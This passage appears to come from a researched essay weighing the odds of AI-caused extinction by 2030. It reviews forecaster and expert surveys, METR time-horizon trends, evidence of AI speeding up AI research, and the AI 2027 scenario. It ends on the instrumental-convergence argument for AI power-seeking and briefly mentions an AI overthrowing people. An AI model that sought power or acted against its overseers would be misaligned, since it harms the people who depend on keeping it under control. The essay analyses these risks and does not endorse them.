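The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because, in July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But such a test can only score questions whose answers people eventually learn, so it has the same limits as a human forecaster's record. The four models also come from two companies and may share blind spots. They can read the human panel's published forecasts too, so the similarity between 0.47% and 0.3% is weak evidence for either figure. For 2050, the models' median is 6%; Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

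### The MIT panel's 21.5%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and elsewhere, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm that might occur between late 2025 and late 2030.

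The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest probability of reaching the worst level, "catastrophic", at 21.5%. This category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons development and copying themselves. The harm could come from malicious users, misaligned AI or an ordinary failure. The estimate assumes that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and it falls to 12% if governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. For misalignment, the category closest to Coxon's fear, the experts gave about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them.

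Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A million deaths is about one person in every 8,000, and the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is some 800 times higher. An event could meet the financial threshold with far fewer deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

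The list of risks also shows that the experts weren't forecasting extinction specifically. They gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information, which few people would expect to kill everyone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm that they could take into account, from physical injury to privacy. On the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the top level for physical harm ranges from a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity. The 21.5% therefore includes the chance of extinction, but the experts did not say how much of the figure it accounts for.

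Saeri and colleagues point out this difference, noting that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn against adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks to which experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, because one event could fall under several of them. News reports can make the study sound closer to Coxon's claim than it is. The Australian site IDM opened its report with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years, although it gave the definition in the next sentence.

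The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave very different probabilities depending on how severe the event was. In the same round as the catastrophe question, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The panel's forecast for a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 was one-fiftieth of that.

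### Surveys that don't ask about 2030

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received responses from 2,778 researchers in October of that year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, called it the largest survey of its kind.

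One survey question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large probabilities.

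AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the same question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

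The doubling of the median may not reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, with many saying 5% or 10% and few saying 7%. When close to half of a group gives at least 10%, a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. In the later survey, only 51% gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

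In the 2023 survey, some researchers got a version of the question that covered only the next 100 years. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that the answer was again 5%, though it calls this the mean rather than the median. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Either way, their answers set only an upper limit on the probability they would give for extinction by 2030.

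Two other groups of researchers have since put the AI Impacts question to very different respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted it for the audience at an event at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60% range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers, and its title states the result.

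The table below gives medians, except for the MIT panel, which reported means. Only its first two rows concern extinction by 2030.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | By 2030 | Later, or with no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% by 2050; 0.38% by 2100 |
| Hadshar | 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% by 2050; 3% by 2100 |
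| Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% by 2050; 2.13% by 2100 |
| Hadshar | 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.35% | 5% by 2050; 12% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.3% | 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 |
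| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% by 2050; 12.3% by 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | No figure |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No figure | 5%, no date |
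| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No figure | 10%, no date |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No figure | 40 to 60%, no date |
| *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* | 241 AI models | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No figure | 10%, no date |

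### Who answers

The Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. One likely reason, according to the study, is that people already worried about AI risk have more reason to attend an event about it. The study also lists two other possible reasons: differences in the wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by starting from a list of published researchers, but most of them don't reply. For the December 2024 survey it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the researchers who didn't reply would have given an average of 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.7% instead of 18.3%.

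AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, and nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond would have said. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI would be less likely to open such a survey, but acknowledged that AI Impacts had tried to reduce this bias and had found no sign that it led people to skip particular questions. The researcher who has led the survey since 2016 says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods seem weaker than they are.

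The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys. If Marks is right about how worried his colleagues are, including more of them would raise the average estimate.

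The views of company insiders are harder to measure. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But Palisade found people through its own contacts and says that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews therefore show that other insiders share Coxon and Hubinger's concern, but not how many do.

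The MIT panel also has a selection problem, because its experts rated only the risks they knew best. People who have spent years studying dangerous capabilities may understand them better than others do, but they may also have chosen the subject because they were already worried about it. When Saeri and colleagues asked the entire panel to pick their top three concerns, 21.6% of the experts included dangerous capabilities. The closeness of this share to the 21.5% probability is a coincidence.

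Policy surveys also don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because they think extinction by 2030 is likely, because they think even a one in a thousand risk is not worth taking, or because they are more concerned about jobs.

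### How the wording changes the answer

Researchers have put both kinds of question to AI models. Estimates from the 241 models were about 10% for extinction or disempowerment at any time. Estimates from AIRO's four models were 0.47% for a catastrophe by 2030, about a twentieth as much, and 12.3% for one by 2100. The two studies used different models and defined the event differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to the deadline. But AIRO's two figures came from the same models on the same day and were for the same event, and moving the date from 2030 to 2100 raised the estimate 26-fold.

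AI researchers' forecasts are sensitive to how a question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, yet the median dates were 69 years apart. In the next survey they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098. Since a change in wording can move a date by decades, estimates of 5% or 10% may not precisely measure what researchers believe about extinction.

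Forecasting specialists can also make mistakes with wording. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match for the world in 2030. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ, because someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 20% of a divided panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute revised its report after critics explained the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

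The announcement of AIRO contrasts the expert panel's estimates of 0.3% and 2% with a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei's figure wasn't for extinction alone, and he gave no date, so some of the apparent gap comes from comparing different events.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Could the low figures for 2030 simply come from people who underestimated AI? The 2022 tournament gives some support for this, since its participants also forecast how well AI would do on several tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened:

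| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But general improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is closer to one large surprise than four.

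The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts did so by more. Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

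The tournament's forecasts also allow a rough estimate of how much the superforecasters' doubts about AI progress lowered their extinction figure. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts gave it 9%. If AI can't cause extinction without first reaching that level, dividing each group's extinction figure by its AGI figure gives the risk once AGI exists:

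Superforecasters: 0.0001% ÷ 1% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000

Experts: 0.02% ÷ 9% ≈ 0.2%, or about one in 450

Disagreement about AGI accounts for a factor of nine in the 200-fold gap between the two groups. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from disagreement about what would happen after AGI. Even if both groups had been certain of AGI by 2030, their estimates of the chance of extinction by that date would have stayed well below 1%.

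This calculation treats each group's medians as the beliefs of one person, and it may understate the correction. AGI in 2027 would leave much more time for a disaster than AGI in late 2030, and anyone who thought even the later date was unlikely had little reason to consider the earlier one carefully. People who misjudged what AI would be able to do might also misjudge how dangerous it would be. In a survey of 78 superforecasters after the tournament, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, so their low figures depended partly on expecting slow progress.

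The experts on the 2026 panel had seen the progress that surprised people in 2022, but their answers don't suggest that it made them much more worried about 2030. Their 0.3% for an AI catastrophe covers about four and a half years, while the earlier experts' 0.35% covered just over eight, so the risk per year is about 50% higher than in 2022. For 2100, the newer panel's figure is lower, at 5% compared with 12%. The two panels have different members, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Experts have underestimated AI before, but a forecaster who wants to get from 0.3% for catastrophe to 10% for extinction by 2030 also needs a reason to think that the panel is wrong about what very capable AI would do, or how quickly it could do it.

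## Whether AI could far surpass people before 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI was more than twelve times as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who finds the panel's overall figure far too low may therefore just expect faster progress. Arguments about speed usually begin with a chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, published by METR, the non-profit where Jurkovic works.

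### METR's time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person would need. AI is typically several times faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a two-hour task. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the AI six attempts at every task. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

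The time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, including the first three in the table below. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

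| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |

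METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its data file now gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR logged no new measurements between 8 May and early October, so the chart lacks the strongest models of the summer and autumn.

METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but faster among more recent models. It doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

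A superintelligence would need some time to act before the end of 2030, so the end of 2029 is a reasonable date to extrapolate to. That is about 45 months after Mythos Preview:

Doubling every four months: 16 × 2^(45/4) ≈ 39,000 hours

Doubling every seven months: 16 × 2^(45/7) ≈ 1,400 hours

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. On the faster trend, AI at the end of 2029 could complete projects that would take one person almost twenty years, and on the slower trend, projects that would take about eight months. The doubling times for both trends come from METR's data.

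Completing a project that would take one person twenty years wouldn't prove that an AI is superhuman, since companies already finish projects of that size by giving them to teams. But an AI that could run such a project alone could probably do most AI research, which might change the trend. The trend could also flatten. METR has seen no sign of this, but notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first.

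### What the chart leaves out

Marcus first objects to the use of a 50% success rate. When METR originally tested Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Nobody has good figures for 95% or 99%. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher reliability to follow the same trend. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon would take about 14 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes.

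How much reliability matters depends on what the AI is doing. A researcher can check an AI's code and throw away the half that fails, but an AI trying to overthrow people can't fail at half the steps of its plan, because people would notice and respond.

METR also has only 31 tasks, out of 228, that take people eight hours or more. It timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't determine the model's limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes. But an error in the starting point changes the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was four hours instead of 16, the trend of doubling every four months would reach any given level eight months later.

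The tasks are also tidier than real work. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has an answer a computer can mark. METR says AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR took its human times from a very small and unrepresentative group. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

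Witkin's conclusion was easier to defend before AI companies began publishing results from their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave success rates for the research tasks that the company's staff hand to AI agents. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The improvement therefore extends beyond neatly defined tests to the company's own research.

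However, these agents are far less capable than METR's chart would suggest. We can fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. At 50% success, the horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. At 80% success, it rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the data.

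In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam also gets 16 minutes at 80% success after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He gets nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates built on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap is growing.

Projections for the end of 2029 are very different if they start from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026. The 80% horizon would reach about 190 hours, or five working weeks, if it doubled every four months, and less than 12 hours if it doubled every seven months. If it kept growing as slowly as it seems to have grown at OpenAI since March, it would reach about an hour.

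Part of the gap arises because the companies and METR count different people's time. METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The trend is also uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could also make the improvement look smaller, since people who trust an agent more will probably give it harder work. Still, Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's chart doesn't show what AI can do unsupervised in an office today.

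### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score and covers more than software. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

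Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. The index therefore supports the faster extrapolation, but this support isn't fully independent because, like METR's tasks, benchmarks are mostly tidy tasks with answers that can be marked.

Epoch AI also tested whether progress has sped up, and found strong evidence that it has on three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon. The best explanation is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can speed up progress in this way even if AI did none of the research.

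It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump to Mythos Preview and found that the answer depends on which model marks the start of the faster period. The index has risen 1.86 times as fast as before if that period starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6, just over two months later. So few models have come out since then that a single strong one can create the appearance of a trend.

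### What would make progress feed on itself

Most people who expect superintelligence before 2030 expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, rather than from steady progress. But research tends to get harder, because people make the easy discoveries first. Self-improvement speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty.

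Suppose each advance in AI doubles the speed of AI research, and the next advance needs one and a half times as much research as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. The intervals shrink so quickly that any number of advances would fit into four years, though in reality something else would run short first. But if each advance needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress then slows, even though AI contributes more each time.

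Nobody has measured these returns well for AI research as a whole. METR tried to measure them on a small scale with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR estimated that making the training another 1% faster costs people about $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that fail. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on each attempt.

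GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The agents found some easy improvements, then ran out of good ideas sooner than people would have. Newer models may keep improving for longer, and these results come from one contest, where two years of work by volunteers had already made new improvements hard to find.

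Computing power is another limit. An AI company can copy an AI researcher thousands of times, but each copy has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and they all share the same chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to about the same rate. At 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 16 times larger after three years, but the number of AI researchers could grow much more than that.

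Companies may not be able to keep buying chips that fast. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reported in November 2026 that some lenders had stopped funding smaller data-centre companies, and that US voters in both parties opposed new data centres near them. But AI companies have more of their own money to spend. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

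Slow steps also limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. In drug research, for example, even a faster thinker has to wait for trial results. In AI research, the slow steps might be waiting for a training run or deciding which experiments justify the computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a possible constraint at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time. The constraint would ease only as AI learned to do those tasks too.

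### Is the loop already running?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It thinks AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's earlier *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) called a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress unprecedented.

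The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it does the analysis. Naam thinks Anthropic's public record partly reflects the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That could be true even if training compute grew no faster than before, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

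Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

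Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a private version that it was plausible the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and says the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, raised that to about 1.7.

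These figures contradict METR's less than they seem to. METR's estimate is higher than Haiku 5.5's because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. If the newest models really are improving fastest, the public will always see the speed-up late. But the estimate will fall if Anthropic's best recent models did well by chance.

Some evidence for a larger effect is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, instead used the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that this would more than double a researcher's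 output. He had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

OpenAI's figures show a large increase in AI labour but, so far, no matching gain in results. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays every day, 11 times as many as in May. The index that OpenAI tracks has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch's long-run estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the index figure covers a different period, starting in August 2025, and work done in October may not appear in a model until 2027.

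One reason is that agents are best at the parts of research that need the least judgement. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people time to correct.

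The central ideas also still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

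Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later result is compatible with that. A company can double its pace because its staff have much better tools, and then stay at the new pace. For the loop to sustain itself, the models built at double speed would have to raise the speed again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the work and isn't confident.

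### AI 2027, graded two ways

The *AI 2027* scenario is specific enough to check, and its accuracy so far depends on the measure. Naam looks at the length of tasks AI can complete. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now be doing software tasks that take people months, which Naam finds is more than 100 times longer than the real research tasks AI can do with an 80% success rate. He adds that the scenario's authors had warned of a gap between benchmarks and the real world, and have since updated their forecasts.

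thezvi puts the actual speed of research several months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI speeds up progress on algorithms by 50% by early 2026 and makes research about four times as fast by March 2027. If that factor rises smoothly, it passes 2.7 in October 2026, so Anthropic's factor of two appears at first to be behind schedule.

But METR's factor of two is for all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, which didn't speed up. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from computing power. Then everything else has to run three times as fast to double the total:

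0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, it contributes a factor of about 2.6, almost exactly what the scenario implies. But the uncertainty is large. Anthropic would be well behind the scenario at METR's low figure of 1.3 and well ahead of it at the high figure of 3.

How much AI speeds up research matters more than task length for whether superintelligence could arrive by 2030, because a company could double its research pace with agents that still need supervision every 15 minutes. Task length is more relevant to whether AI could soon work unsupervised. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on both faster research and longer tasks, because its Agent-4 does the research itself.

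### When forecasters expect AGI

METR's report surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

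Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, and OpenAI's results by type of task are a reason to doubt that.

OpenAI's own target is slightly later. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported. OpenAI says it met the first target on time. Meeting the second would leave 33 months until the end of 2030 for that researcher's successors to become superintelligent and then act.

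Forecasters outside the companies mostly give later dates. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032, although they expected a "weakly general" one in August 2028. Despite three years of rapid progress, the 2032 date is only about a year earlier than their estimate in 2023. Even if 2032 is a good estimate, AGI could easily arrive two or three years earlier or later.

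The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more sceptical. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could automate AI research and become dangerous long before it was a better judge or therapist than nine out of ten people in those jobs.

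The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An expert who holds both views gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. They could still give it a meaningful chance by 2030, because a median doesn't show how widely someone's guesses are spread.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much companies improve them. If he is right, extending METR's trend to 2029 is a mistake, because the method behind it will stop working. But language models might still help researchers find the method that replaces them. LeCun's view would then be a reason to expect a delay. The length of the delay would depend on how good the models get at research before they reach their limit.

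The pauses at AI companies in 2026 don't seem to have changed these dates. The institute surveyed its panel, and Metaculus published its July figures, before OpenAI announced that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents kept improving through October. METR's November report, by contrast, led many people to expect superintelligence sooner, according to thezvi.

On the four-month trend, a pause of a full year would remove three doublings, cutting the horizon at the end of 2029 from 39,000 hours (nearly twenty years of work) to about 4,900 (two and a half years). Every leading developer would have to stop for the year, since a pause at one company would only let the others catch up.

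## Whether advanced AI would turn against people

An AI could do twenty years of work without supervision and still be no danger to anyone. To cause extinction, it would also have to act against people, and experts disagree about whether it would as much as they disagree about the pace of progress. The argument that it would was mostly theoretical for a long time, but since July 2026 experts have also argued about the attack on Hugging Face.

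### The argument from instrumental goals

Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard wording in 2012. He wrote that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims would help achieve a wide range of final goals.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this wording obscures a gap in the argument. Power may well be useful to agents with many different goals, but that doesn't mean they will pursue it, let alone until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

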